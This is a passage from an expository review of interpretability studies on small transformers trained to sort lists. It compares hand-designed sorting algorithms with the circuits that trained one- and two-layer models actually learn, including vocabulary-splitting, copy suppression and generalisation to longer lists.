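| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 |

All ten sorters kept the same connections after pruning, and their remaining tables had an average correlation of 0.96, so the sorting result doesn't depend on a single run.

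Models that fail on longer inputs tend to rely on layer normalisation in ways that no linear operation can imitate, and to need many more of their connections than models that succeed on them. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When they required a match only at the training lengths, three of the six still needed true layer normalisation and the other three did not. At least some models therefore seem to use a complicated mechanism even where they give the right answers.

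Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a simple program. The link isn't strict, since the table shows that the method also succeeded on a few models that didn't generalise. Failure also doesn't prove that a model has no simple program. The method failed on five language models that generalised with 100% accuracy at every length tested, and Huang and colleagues attribute those failures to layer normalisation.

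## Do trained one-layer models sort the way the designs do?

Qi and Zhong trained three small sorters and computed the QK and OV circuits of each. All three have one layer, one head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. Each has a 56-dimensional residual stream and about 15,000 parameters, while Leviathan's hand-built sorter has 166 non-zero parameters.

| Model | Training batches | Final loss | Lists sorted correctly |
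|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, distinct values | about 5,000 | 0.0006 | all 3,003 possible sets of numbers |
| Bidirectional, with repeats | 5,000 | 0.0003 | all in the first test, all but two of a million more |
| Causal, with repeats | about 9,000 | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of harder ones |

Lists with few different digits are harder to sort. Uniformly random digits rarely produce a list like 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1, and a causal model trained on lists of uniformly random digits often confused 0 and 1 near the middle of it. Qi and Zhong therefore switched to training lists made by first picking a set of digits and then drawing the list from that set.

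The results surprised the researchers because the causal model with repeats has an easier task than the bidirectional model. The causal model's lists always have ten numbers, and it can use the numbers it has already written.

### Distinct values and the next-larger method

The sorter for distinct values closely matches the next-larger method. At every output position, the head attends to numbers larger than the last one written, and usually more to the smaller ones among them. The largest entries of the OV circuit lie on the diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to. The positions of the list numbers hardly affect the attention scores. Query positions towards the end of the output slightly favour larger numbers, but not enough to change the pattern.

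The match gets worse for large gaps. With ten numbers out of 15, only five are missing, so the next number is at most six above the last one. A gap of six occurs only when all five missing numbers fall between two neighbors in the sorted list, which happens in nine of the 3,003 possible sets. The trained model gives the last number written more attention than a number six or more above it. This is a flaw only for gaps of six, since larger gaps never occur. The model's highest loss was on a list containing 0 and 6 to 14, which has such a gap.

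The model still sorts that list correctly. Qi and Zhong think this is because all nine sets appeared in training. The direct path could also help. In the hand-built sorter it raises the logit of the last number, but training can make it lower that logit instead.

### Repeats and the k-th-element method

The trained bidirectional model matches the k-th-element method. In that design, a list number a adds min(0, a − x) to the logit of each output x, and the start token adds a multiple of x that grows with the position k. Qi and Zhong plotted what each token in the trained model contributes to the logits when it gets all the attention. Each digit gives a roughly piecewise linear curve that peaks at that digit, and all the curves have the same slopes. The start token raises the logits of larger digits.

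The attention also fits the design. At most positions, the head attends almost equally to the digits 0 to 8, whatever the query token is. Its attention to the start token, relative to the digits, rises almost linearly with k, as the term k + ½ requires.

There are two exceptions. The head attends less to the digit 9 than to the others, which makes little difference because min(0, 9 − x) is 0 for every possible output. For the first output, the head attends more to small digits instead of spreading its attention evenly. It seems to search for the minimum directly, much as the next-larger method does at its first step.

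Qi and Zhong list both of the bidirectional model's known errors and two of the causal model's:

| Model | List | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | one 0, seven 9s | second output is 5 instead of 9 |
| Bidirectional | two 8s, eight 9s | second output is 9 instead of 8 |
| Causal | five 1s, five 9s | sixth output is 8 instead of 9 |
| Causal | six 8s, four 9s | seventh output is 8 instead of 9 |

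All four errors occur where the sorted list changes from one value to the next, which is where the k-th-element method has its smallest margins. For the list with one 0 and seven 9s, the function for the second output is F₁(x) = −x + 1.5x = x/2 for x from 0 to 9. It peaks at 9 but rises by only ½ per step. After the softmax divides it by 9.5, neighbouring logits differ by about 0.05 of the OV circuit's scale, so a slight bend in one of the learned curves could move the peak to 5. The errors are only weak evidence for this method, because any method that has to count copies would probably be least reliable at the same places.

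### Why the causal model did worse

The causal model with repeats seems to mix the two methods. When the last number is between 0 and 4, the head attends about equally to the keys from 0 to 4, as in the k-th-element method. When the last number is between 5 and 9, the head's attention among the keys from 5 to 9 partly favours numbers larger than the last one, as in the next-larger method. Qi and Zhong say they aren't completely sure of this interpretation.

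Their explanation is that the next-larger method is easier to start learning but harder to get right when values repeat. The causal model can learn either method, so it starts with the next-larger one and has trouble switching. The bidirectional model doesn't receive its own outputs as input, so it can learn only the k-th-element method. The QK circuit's changes during training fit this account. The next-larger pattern appeared early, and the attention then became more even for the smallest query numbers but not for the larger ones.

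A test by Qi and Zhong supports this explanation. They trained a causal model whose query vector did not depend on the last token. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and the model sorted every test list correctly. Its OV circuit showed the same piecewise linear curves as the bidirectional model's. The architecture could therefore sort these lists all along, and the extra information had led training to a worse solution.

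A head with a fixed query still has enough information for the k-th-element method, because the numbers already written are among its keys. Suppose the head attends equally to every number, and the position embedding of each written number adds 2x to the logit of x. After k outputs, this adds 2kx. The start token adds another ½x, giving the (2k + ½)x that the causal version of the method needs. For [1, 4, 4] after the first 1, the logits for 1, 4 and 5 are proportional to 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so the model would write 4. The trained model may use a different mechanism.

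Changing the loss also helped, but less. When Qi and Zhong clipped individual losses at 0.02, so that perfecting easy predictions no longer reduced the loss, accuracy rose to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on harder ones. In a model with 300 dimensions, the same change removed the last few errors they could find, although they say this may have been luck.

### More than one head

Bagiński and Kolly also trained attention-only models on lists of distinct values at a hackathon in January 2023 (*One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*). Their one-layer model attends to numbers greater than the current one and gives more weight to closer ones. This pattern was clearest with a single head, and they found more complex algorithms in models with more heads.

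They also tried models with no layers, which can only use the current token. Such a model can do no better than guess the most likely next number, which is usually the current number plus one. For ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50, this guess is right for about a fifth of the steps from one number to the next, so nearly all of a sorter's accuracy has to come from attention.

Callum McDougall published a two-head sorting transformer as an interpretability puzzle in October 2023. It has one layer, with layer normalisation and no MLP, and it sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, a 2024 blog post by Einar and Jasmina Urdshals, describes a one-head model that reached 100% accuracy on the same task after about 100 training steps, so the second head was not necessary.

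McDougall's published solution is again the next-larger method, but one of the two heads copies numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other copies most of the rest.

The solution also explains an apparent mistake. When three numbers x < y < z are close together and x is the last one written, the model often attends more to z than to y, yet it correctly outputs y. This happens because the OV circuit copies the number attended to but also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

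For example, suppose attending to a number adds 10 to its own logit, 3 to that of its smaller neighbour and −3 to that of its larger neighbour. If y gets 45% of the attention and z gets 55%, the logit for y is 4.5 + 1.65 = 6.15, and the logit for z is 5.5 − 1.35 = 4.15. With these values, y wins whenever it gets more than 35% of the attention. In the hand-built circuit that passes on just two numbers, overlap between tokens had the opposite effect, and the correct number could need more than three quarters of the attention.

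The uneven OV circuit also appears in the one-head model. *Measuring structure development* reports stripes parallel to the OV diagonal that formed around step 1,000, long after accuracy had reached 100%. The stripes mean that an attended number's effect on an output depends on the distance between the two, as in McDougall's solution.

Lists with large jumps are adversarial examples for McDougall's model, and they are rare in its training data. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the same weakness in their own version of the model. They divided its QK circuits into regions according to which head copies the current number and which copies the next one. In the regions next to the diagonal, where most training examples fall, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.04. In three regions further away, each with less than 0.5% of the examples, it was between 0.30 and 0.62. A loss of 0.6 corresponds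 to a probability of about 55% for the correct number, compared with 96% or more in the common regions.

One region had no training examples, and there larger numbers got higher scores, which is the wrong order. Training corrects the order only where examples depend on it, whereas a hand-built QK table has the right order everywhere because its designer wrote one rule for all gaps.

### How two heads come to split the numbers

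Urdshals and Urdshals followed this two-head model through training. Its residual stream has 96 dimensions and each head has 48. They trained it on 150,000 lists in batches of 512, with weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero. The model went through three stages:

1. **Rapid learning.** The loss fell steeply over roughly the first hundred steps, and diagonals began to form in both OV circuits.
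2. **Overlapping heads.** The loss levelled off. Both heads copied, and the ranges of numbers they copied partly overlapped.
3. **Vocabulary-splitting.** The heads divided the numbers into separate, unbroken regions, each of which only one head copied. The loss on ordinary lists fell further, but the loss on lists of closely spaced numbers did not.

Splitting may help because it lets the attention scores fall more steeply, which separates neighbouring values better, as in the hand-built sorter. In a one-head sorter, the scores have to keep falling from the smallest number to the largest. If a head copies only the numbers in a short region, its scores mainly need to be in order within that region, so the same total range of scores allows a steeper slope.

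To test this, Urdshals and Urdshals averaged the slopes across regions, giving more weight to those that occur often in training, and divided the average by the overall size of the QK entries. If the slopes are just steep enough to separate typical neighbours, the slope times the mean gap should be about the same for every dataset. The fitted line for this product is almost flat, at 0.468 plus 0.004 times the mean gap, even though the mean gaps vary by about a factor of ten. The regions also get larger as the mean gap grows.

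The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the slopes directly to see whether the model would then sort different gaps best. Their calculation also assumes that the scores fall in a straight line and that every gap equals the mean.

Adding heads did not always divide the numbers into more regions. In a three-head model, two heads divided most of the numbers between them, and the third eventually counteracted them. In a four-head model, one head came to cover the whole range after about 150,000 steps and did most of the sorting, while two others made small adjustments. These results are consistent with the more complex algorithms that Bagiński and Kolly found in models with several heads.

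### One head against the other

The result was different when Urdshals and Urdshals trained on more closely spaced lists, removing lists with large average gaps until the mean gap was about 2.2 instead of 4.7. The two heads split the numbers between them at first, but one head's regions kept shrinking until the other head copied the whole range. The head with the shrinking regions ended up with an OV circuit whose diagonal entries were all negative. Because the two heads had similar QK circuits, it lowered the logits of the same numbers that the other head raised.

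This is copy suppression, a term from research on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and four colleagues describe a head that acts when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. The head finds that token and lowers its logit, which makes the model less overconfident. They could explain 76.9% of the head's effect this way. If an ablation removes the head that copies, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss.

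The sorter's version can't work in quite the same way because its two heads are in the same layer. The suppressing head can't use the copying head's output, so it can only attend to the same numbers independently.

Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy didn't change, but the loss rose slightly and the output probabilities became more spread out. So the suppressing head makes this model's predictions more confident, which is the opposite of what suppression does in GPT-2 Small.

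It isn't obvious how subtraction can increase confidence. Suppose the suppressing head subtracts s times the attention it gives each number. If it gives the correct number a share b and a rival a smaller share b′, it reduces the correct number's lead over the rival by s(b − b′), so the extra confidence must come from something else. The heads' attention may differ on the lists that matter, the OV circuit may have useful off-diagonal entries, or the final layer normalisation may enlarge what remains after the subtraction.

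Urdshals and Urdshals reconcile the two cases by suggesting that copy suppression adjusts confidence to match accuracy. GPT-2 Small is often wrong, so it benefits from less confidence, whereas a perfect sorter benefits from more. But the same explanation would fit almost any part that lowers the loss without changing accuracy, because such a part can only do so by changing the probabilities. The similarity to GPT-2 Small is clearer in the shape of the OV circuit than in what the head does.

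### How the training gaps decide

In the two-head models, the spread of the gaps matters as well as their average size. Urdshals and Urdshals varied both in several ways, including filtering out widely spaced lists, changing the list length and drawing the gaps from a fixed range. Besides splitting and suppression, they found a third form, one-head sorting, in which the second head's circuits are orders of magnitude weaker than the first's. These are some of their results for numbers from 0 to 50:

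| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | one-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | one-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | copy suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | copy suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | vocabulary-splitting |
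| Ten random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | vocabulary-splitting |
| Ten numbers, filtered | 2.0 | 1.6 | one-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, filtered | 2.2 | 2.2 | copy suppression |
| Ten numbers, filtered | 2.7 | 3.9 | vocabulary-splitting |
| 23 random numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | one-head sorting |
| 22 random numbers | 2.3 | 2.6 | vocabulary-splitting |

When the gaps come from a fixed range, the mean gap stays close to 5 while the variance rises, and the form changes from one-head sorting to copy suppression and then to splitting. With the filtered lists, these changes happen in the same order but at smaller gaps.

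Urdshals and Urdshals explain this as a trade-off between how much a second head lowers the loss and the weight decay penalty on its weights. On varied lists, the second head lowers the loss enough to outweigh the penalty on large weights. On more uniform lists it helps less, so weight decay shrinks it. A head with small weights can't dominate a region of the vocabulary, but it can still make small corrections across the whole range. On the most uniform lists, even these corrections lower the loss too little to offset the penalty.

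The sizes of the weights support this account. Urdshals and Urdshals classified the models by their circuits, without consulting the weights, yet the weaker head's relative size fell in a separate range for each of the three forms. But they did not vary the strength of weight decay, which would be the most direct test.

The mean and variance don't fully determine the form. At a variance of 3.9, models show splitting when the mean gap is 2.7 but one-head sorting when it is 4.8. Ten filtered numbers and 23 random ones have almost the same mean and variance but lead to different forms. The fixed ranges also exclude gaps of 1, so models trained on them never have to separate consecutive numbers, which may partly explain why one head is enough. Where random seeds gave different forms, the table lists the most common one.

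The final mechanism can also depend on earlier training data, not only on the most recent. Urdshals and Urdshals took a model that had split the numbers and continued its training on closely spaced lists, and it switched to copy suppression. They also continued training a model that already used copy suppression, this time on ordinary lists, and it kept that mechanism.

It is also unclear how well any of these models handle spacing that wasn't in their training data. The model trained on closely spaced lists had a much higher loss on ordinary lists. Among Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer models, those that sort with a single attention layer fail on lists of consecutive integers.

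### Is the split solution simpler?

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that vocabulary-splitting is simpler than having two heads with overlapping ranges. Their main evidence is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power of the LLC, apart from a logarithmic factor.

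In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d dimensions, the LLC is d/2. A direction in which the weights can move without affecting the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A lower LLC therefore means that fewer details of the weights matter. To estimate it, Urdshals and Urdshals sampled weights around the trained ones and measured how much higher the loss was, on average, than at the trained weights.

The LLC rose while the model learned to sort and fell as the heads divided the numbers between them. It also fell without weight decay, although the circuits were noisier and the division was less clear. Urdshals and Urdshals take this as a sign that networks tend towards simpler solutions even without pressure to do so.

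The link between the split and the fall in the LLC is less certain. The one-head model can't split the numbers between heads, but its LLC also fell slightly around the time its OV stripes formed, so at least some of the fall must have another cause. The blog post *Measuring structure development* says the evidence that the split caused the fall isn't conclusive.

The LLC also missed some changes, such as the third head's switch to copy suppression in the three-head model. It is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model in training never quite reaches, so its values are more useful for comparing stages of training than as absolute measurements. The estimates also depend on sampling settings that there is no exact rule for choosing.

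A second measure, Circuit Rank, adds up the ranks of all the QK and OV circuits. It starts at 192 in the two-head model, because each of the four circuits has rank 48. Without layer normalisation, Circuit Rank fell sharply early in training, when the circuits had a very regular pattern but the model sorted only 20% of lists correctly. A low rank can therefore reflect a simple solution that sorts badly. Without weight decay, the rank didn't change at all, even though the heads specialised.

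A sorter is easier to build by hand without layer normalisation, but the model trained with weight decay learned much more slowly without it and never reached perfect accuracy. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay as well, the circuits became able to sort much sooner. They suspect that weight decay had been pushing the model towards simple patterns that can't sort.

### Designed parts and learned extras

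The trained one-layer sorters contain most parts of the two designs, but with exceptions that follow the training data:

| Part of the design | In the trained models |
|---|---|
| Scores that fall as numbers rise above the last one | present, but unreliable for rare gaps |
| Blocking of numbers up to the last one | present for distinct values, but too weak at the largest gaps |
| OV circuit that copies | present, with extra entries off the diagonal |
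| Piecewise linear curves and a growing share for the start token | present in the bidirectional model, except at the first output |
| Use of positions to repair the next-larger method | at most partly present in the causal model with repeats |

Other features have no counterpart in the designs, and a designer would have had little reason to add them:

- Two heads divide the numbers into regions, although one head can sort the whole range.
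- One head subtracts what the other copies, although accuracy is the same without it.
- The OV circuit favours slightly smaller numbers, which makes up for attention to the wrong number. In the hand-built next-larger sorter, the right number always gets the most attention.
- The bidirectional model finds the first output by a different method from the rest, although the formula for the k-th element covers that position too.

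## What happens when a model has more layers than sorting needs?

One attention layer with one head is enough to sort distinct numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues gave their models a second layer to see whether they would learn to use it. After training, some models depended on it and others didn't use it. Of these two-layer models, only those that depend on the second layer can sort lists much longer than the ones they were trained on.

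### Two outcomes from the same data

Each layer has one attention head and an MLP. Attention is causal, and there are no positional encodings. In early trials that used positional encodings, tokens attended to themselves in ways that were hard to interpret but necessary to the models.

Each training list has 16 distinct numbers. Every batch contains 4,096 new lists, so lists almost never repeat within a run. Training lasts 60,000 steps and continues long after accuracy reaches 100%. The runs use the same data in the same order and differ only in their starting weights.

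To find out which layers a trained model uses, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second layer's attention and kept its MLP. Each model then sorted either every list or almost none. The researchers call the models that still worked single-stage and the others two-stage. Removing the first layer's attention reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to zero in every model.

The single-stage and two-stage models both sort lists of 16 perfectly. The two-stage models stay almost perfect on longer lists, up to those containing the whole vocabulary, while the single-stage models get steadily worse.

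The head in a single-stage model works much like the next-larger method with a gentle slope. It usually attends most to the correct next number and somewhat to larger ones. Sometimes it attends most to a larger number, but the output is still right. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the head picks out a few candidates, and that the MLPs and the unembedding then select one.

### Crowded lists

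When a list of K distinct numbers is drawn from a vocabulary of N, on average a fraction K/N of its gaps are 1. For 16 numbers out of 256, that is one gap in 16, or about one per list, so single gaps of 1 are common in training but runs of them are rare. Three particular gaps in a row are all 1 in about one list in 4,900. With 128 numbers from the same vocabulary, this happens in about one list in eight, and with all 256, every gap is 1.

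Runs of consecutive numbers matter because a head in a next-larger sorter has to separate the correct number from the ones just above it. If the last number is 40 and the list continues with 41 and 60, the head can easily score 41 higher, but if the list continues with 41, 42, 43 and 44, small errors in the scores can put the wrong number first. A hand-built QK table has no such errors, but in the trained models the first head's scores form a jagged curve across the vocabulary, so neighbouring numbers can be out of order.

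Yan, Swersky and colleagues had already found both parts of the problem in *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), where they trained a transformer to sort up to eight numbers between 0 and 255. It often confused close values, such as 53 and 54, and sorted fewer than 10% of 100-number lists correctly. Changes to the model, including binary codes for the numbers, made it accurate on lists of up to eight numbers but not on longer ones. After about eight outputs its attention became diffuse, and it often repeated the same number.

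Yan and colleagues solved this by adding a small network that masks each number once the model has written it. The attention then only has to find the smallest number left, and the model sorted lists of 100 numbers without error. In the hand-built sorter, the score of −100 serves the same purpose.

Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two observations by noting that close values are rare at the training length and common at longer ones. They tested this with runs of consecutive integers, which single-stage models handle badly even in short lists. After training on lists of 32 numbers, single-stage models predicted 89% of the numbers correctly on a fully consecutive list, or more than three mistakes per list, while two-stage models made none. A fully consecutive list would appear about once in 10³⁹ training examples.

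Training on longer lists fixes this weakness but makes models worse at handling large gaps between numbers, which are rare in such lists. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 got every number right on a fully consecutive list. Every model handles gaps up to some size and fails abruptly beyond it, and that limit falls as the training lists get longer. For a given training length, two-stage models usually have a higher limit than single-stage ones.

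### How the two layers divide the gaps

Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that two-stage models can sort crowded lists because their layers specialise. The first layer mostly handles small gaps, and the second handles large ones.

The first head's attention fits this account. As the gap to the next number grows, the head attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already written, none of which can be the answer.

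Ablation also supports this division of work between the layers. Without the second attention layer, most two-stage models still predict the next number perfectly when the gap is 1, although they can no longer sort ordinary lists. A minority fail even at gaps of 1, so the division varies between models. It also varies with the size of the current number. At a gap of 1, accuracy without the second attention layer was close to chance when the current number was small, and close to 100% when it was above about 250. At a gap of 10, accuracy levelled off at around 70%, and at a gap of 50 it was near zero throughout.

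The strongest evidence comes from two tests on 23 two-stage models, trained on lists of 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. In one test, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first head to attend to a number they chose, but only along the path that bypasses the second head. In the other, they forced the second head's attention instead. In both, they counted how often the model output the chosen number.

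Once the gap reached 20, forcing the second head almost always changed the output to the chosen number, while forcing the first head almost never did. At a gap of 1, the results varied widely between models, and forcing either head alone was enough on about 20% of inputs. The second layer therefore decides the answer at large gaps and can also influence it at small ones.

Models trained on shorter lists add some support. Every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorted lists of 256 essentially perfectly, but none trained on fewer numbers did. Among models trained on only four numbers, those whose first head attended more to the list at gaps of 1 tended to be more accurate at length 256, with a correlation of 0.77. The link may not be causal, because nobody changed the first head's attention during training to test whether accuracy on longer lists would improve.

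### A narrower search for the second head

At average gaps, the second head attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first head. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the first head helps by giving the second an upper bound.

This can work even when the first head attends to the wrong number. Suppose the last number written is 250 and the list also contains 255, 262 and 290, so the next number should be 255. If the first head attends to 262 instead, the answer still can't be larger than 262, so the second head only has to rank the numbers between 250 and 262. Any list number above the last one written gives a valid upper bound.

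To examine this, Gatmiry and colleagues calculated the second head's scores for cases in which the first head attends to just one number. Each score could depend on the current number, the candidate, and the numbers that the first head attended to at their two positions. The number attended to at the current position had a large effect on the scores, while the one attended to at the candidate's position had almost none. High scores appeared in a band from the current number up to the number that the first head had attended to at the current position, as they would if that number served as an upper bound.

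They also set the current number to 250 and varied the bound. The second head's top candidate usually lay between the two and rose with the bound, but levelled off at about 300. When the first head's attention was split equally among several numbers, the top candidate depended mainly on the smallest of them, which is useful for sorting because the smallest is the tightest bound.

The first MLP passes the bound to the second head. In 13 of the 15 two-stage models tested for this, accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points when the second head used only the first MLP's output. The other two, both with a vocabulary of 1,024, also used other parts of the residual stream.

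A bound makes the QK circuit easier to learn because the circuit's scores only need to be in order within a short window. One-layer models get a similar advantage by splitting the vocabulary between heads, but each head's regions are fixed, while the bounded window moves with the current number. The second head's scores are smoother within the window than the first head's are across the vocabulary.

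However, the pattern does not hold when the bound is very close to the current number, as it usually is in a very long list. The upper bound may therefore explain success on moderately longer lists, but on the longest lists the first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more.

Counts of how many numbers get substantial attention point the same way. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the keys with an attention weight above 0.04:

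| List length | Two-stage, first head | Two-stage, second head | Single-stage, first head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (training) | about 1.5 | about 1.5 | about 3.6 |
| 128 | 3.1 | not given | 8.7 |
| 256 | not given | about 6 | not given |

The second head's count grows faster than the first head's in two-stage models. However, the counts could understate how diffuse attention becomes on long lists. A head that spread its attention evenly over 30 keys would have a count of zero, because each key would get only about 0.033.

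### What selects the solution

Small changes to the starting weights are enough to determine which solution a model learns. When Gatmiry and colleagues drew the weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models were two-stage. Raising the standard deviation to 0.013 in the second layer made all of them two-stage, and raising it to 0.012 in the first layer left none two-stage.

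| What varied | Setting | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scale (vocabulary 128) | 0.01 in both layers | 26% |
| | first layer 0.01, second layer 0.013 | 100% |
| | first layer 0.012, second layer 0.01 | 0% |
| Vocabulary size | 64 | almost none |
| | 512 | most |
| Embedding width (vocabulary 256) | 32 | 100% |
| | 80 | 0% |

The paper gives a plausible but unproved explanation for the effect of scale: a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients, so it develops structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes, training no longer needs to change the second. In single-stage models, the second head almost never attends to the number that the model outputs, which suggests that it never became useful.

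Pushing the second layer too far can make a model worse at sorting. Among the models with a scale of 0.013 in that layer, the one that did worst on longer lists relied more on its second layer than on its first, and its layers divided the gaps less clearly. Changing the scale of both layers together has less predictable effects. Very small scales produced each solution about half the time, very large ones produced almost only single-stage models, and the results in between followed no steady trend.

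Vocabulary size and embedding width probably affect which solution training finds because a larger vocabulary makes it harder for one head to tell neighbouring numbers apart, while a wider embedding makes it easier. With a vocabulary of 256, the two solutions were equally common at an embedding width of about 61. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that training uses the second layer when the task is hard for the available capacity, but they did not directly test whether crowding in the embedding is the cause.

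### A second head can replace the second layer

The failure on longer lists depends on the layer having only one head. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every two-layer model of width 64 was single-stage and sorted longer lists. One-layer models also sorted longer lists with two heads, but failed with one.

A one-layer model has no later head to receive an upper bound, so passing one can't be necessary for sorting longer lists. The successful models all use at least two heads. In 20 one-layer models with two heads and a width of 128, removing either head eliminated most of the accuracy, although each head was large enough to do the task alone. Vocabulary-splitting would explain why the models need both, but these experiments did not test for it.

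Four-layer models with one head per layer follow the same rule. With equal starting scales, all 50 models needed at least their first two layers. Halving the starting scale in the last three layers produced 14 models that needed only the first layer, and those failed on longer lists. All the others succeeded. However, Gatmiry and colleagues found that the mechanism did not extend neatly to deeper models. The layers that a deeper model used did not divide the gaps cleanly among themselves, and the number of candidates did not shrink from layer to layer.

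Even one layer with one head can be enough if the training data are different. The sorter that Huang and colleagues turned back into a short program has one layer and one head, and it could sort lists longer than those in training. Its training lists varied in length, and random offsets ensured that every position embedding was trained. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* predicts that sorting should generalise because a short RASP-L program solves it. It likewise reports good results at length 50 for models trained on mixed lengths with a maximum of 35 or more. The single-stage failure is therefore better explained by training one head on sparse lists of a single length than by a limit of one-layer models.

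### Finding a minimum and making change

Using more heads or layers doesn't always help. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture to find the smallest number in lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again, some models needed the second attention layer and others didn't, but here the single-stage models did better than the two-stage ones on longer lists.

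Two-stage models make more mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum, while single-stage models make more when the list has duplicates. When a competing number appears n times, the model needs a larger score margin, which grows with log n. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the second layer helps provide this margin.

The two-stage weakness appears much sooner in longer lists. The average distance between the smallest and second-smallest numbers is about 240 in a list of 16 and about 32 in a list of 128. Lists with many copies of one number are rare at both lengths, because a given number appears on average once in every 4,096 draws. The reversal therefore fits the paper's explanation, although the paper does not analyse how these models work in as much detail as it does for sorting.

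The third task is to make change greedily. The model receives a set of coin values and a target, and repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that doesn't exceed what remains. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, it should output the remainders 6, 1 and 0. Each step is a search for the next smaller number, rather than the next larger one as in sorting.

Models trained with eight coin values tended to do better on larger sets if they relied more on the second attention layer. The relationship was weaker than for sorting, and the models did not fall into two clear groups. Many lost only part of their accuracy when Gatmiry and colleagues removed that layer.

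### Earlier models that needed two layers

Two earlier studies also found sorting models whose layers performed different functions, but in both studies the second layer performed a step that the task required.

In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) trained a model to sort items by shape, then by colour within each shape, then by texture. Each attribute had five possible values. The items carried random labels instead of positions. These labels increased along the list, and a short list could already use labels that longer lists would need. Training lists had 5 to 25 items, and test lists had 26 to 50.

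| Model | Order information | Item accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | random labels | 76.49% |
| One layer, two heads | random labels | 91.01% |
| Two layers, one head each | random labels | 99.60% |
| Two layers, one head each | learned positions | 73.15% |
| Two layers, one head each | sinusoidal positions | 57.04% |

These figures include partial credit for each correct feature, and the model always received the correct earlier outputs. The one-layer models were wider to keep the number of parameters similar. They did well at the start and end of the output but failed in the middle.

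One head struggles here because each item's embedding is a sum of vectors for its features, so for a given query, a key's score is also a sum, with one part for each feature. Suppose circles come before squares, the colours run from red through purple to blue, and the model has just written a purple circle. If the only other items are a red circle, already written, and a red square, the red square should come next, so squares must score higher than circles. If the other items are a blue circle and a blue square, the blue circle should come next, so circles must score higher. The scores can't meet both conditions, so a single head can't put all the items in the right order, and the MLP after it would have to correct the result.

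In the two-layer models, the first head attends to unsorted items with the same shape as the current one, and the second attends almost only to the next item in the output. Li and McClelland found this pattern across random seeds.

In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) sorted numbers from 1 to 100 but allowed repeats. Their main models had two layers, 16 heads per layer and no positional encodings. The second layer was again necessary, because a one-layer model without positional encodings can't handle repeats in lists of varying length.

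The training lists had up to 20 numbers, and 80% of them had five or fewer. More training data raised accuracy at length 50 from 64% to almost 90%, but accuracy at length 100 stayed below 1%. Adding layers, up to 12 in total, did not help at length 100 either.

Awasthi and Gupta raised sorting accuracy at length 100 to 52.4% by adding an auxiliary task. Given a list and one number from it, the model had to output the number that follows it in sorted order. They alternated between training steps on this task and on sorting, with a separate output layer for each. Accuracy reached 92.6% when they also changed a tenth of the training lists to contain many repeats. Without the auxiliary task, accuracy stayed close to zero even with these lists.

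The extra repeats probably helped because longer lists have more repeats, as well as different spacing. A random list of 20 numbers from 1 to 100 has about two repeats on average, while a list of 100 has about 37.

Among the related tasks, training the model to complete a run of identical numbers improved sorting only slightly, and training it to identify the rarer of two numbers made sorting worse. Awasthi and Gupta suggest that an auxiliary task helps most when it matches the mechanism the model already tends to learn.

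Comparing the residual stream at each stage with the tokens' embedding and unembedding vectors revealed the mechanism. At the separator, the smallest number stood out after the first attention layer. At each number in the output, the second attention layer produced two peaks, one for the current number and one for the next. For example, when the model sorted 5, 17, 43, 78 and 92, the output position holding 43 had peaks for 43 and 78. The last MLP then removed the peak for 43, leaving the one for 78. Training on the auxiliary task made these intermediate results more accurate, especially on longer lists.

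They also designed a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer that works in a similar way and handles repeated numbers. Its first layer marks each number in the input with +1 and each number in the output with −1. In the second layer, one head averages these marks over all copies of the current number. If the average is positive, some copies are still missing from the output, and the model writes the number again. The other head finds the next larger number and gives it a small positive score, ε, so the model writes that number once the average falls to zero.

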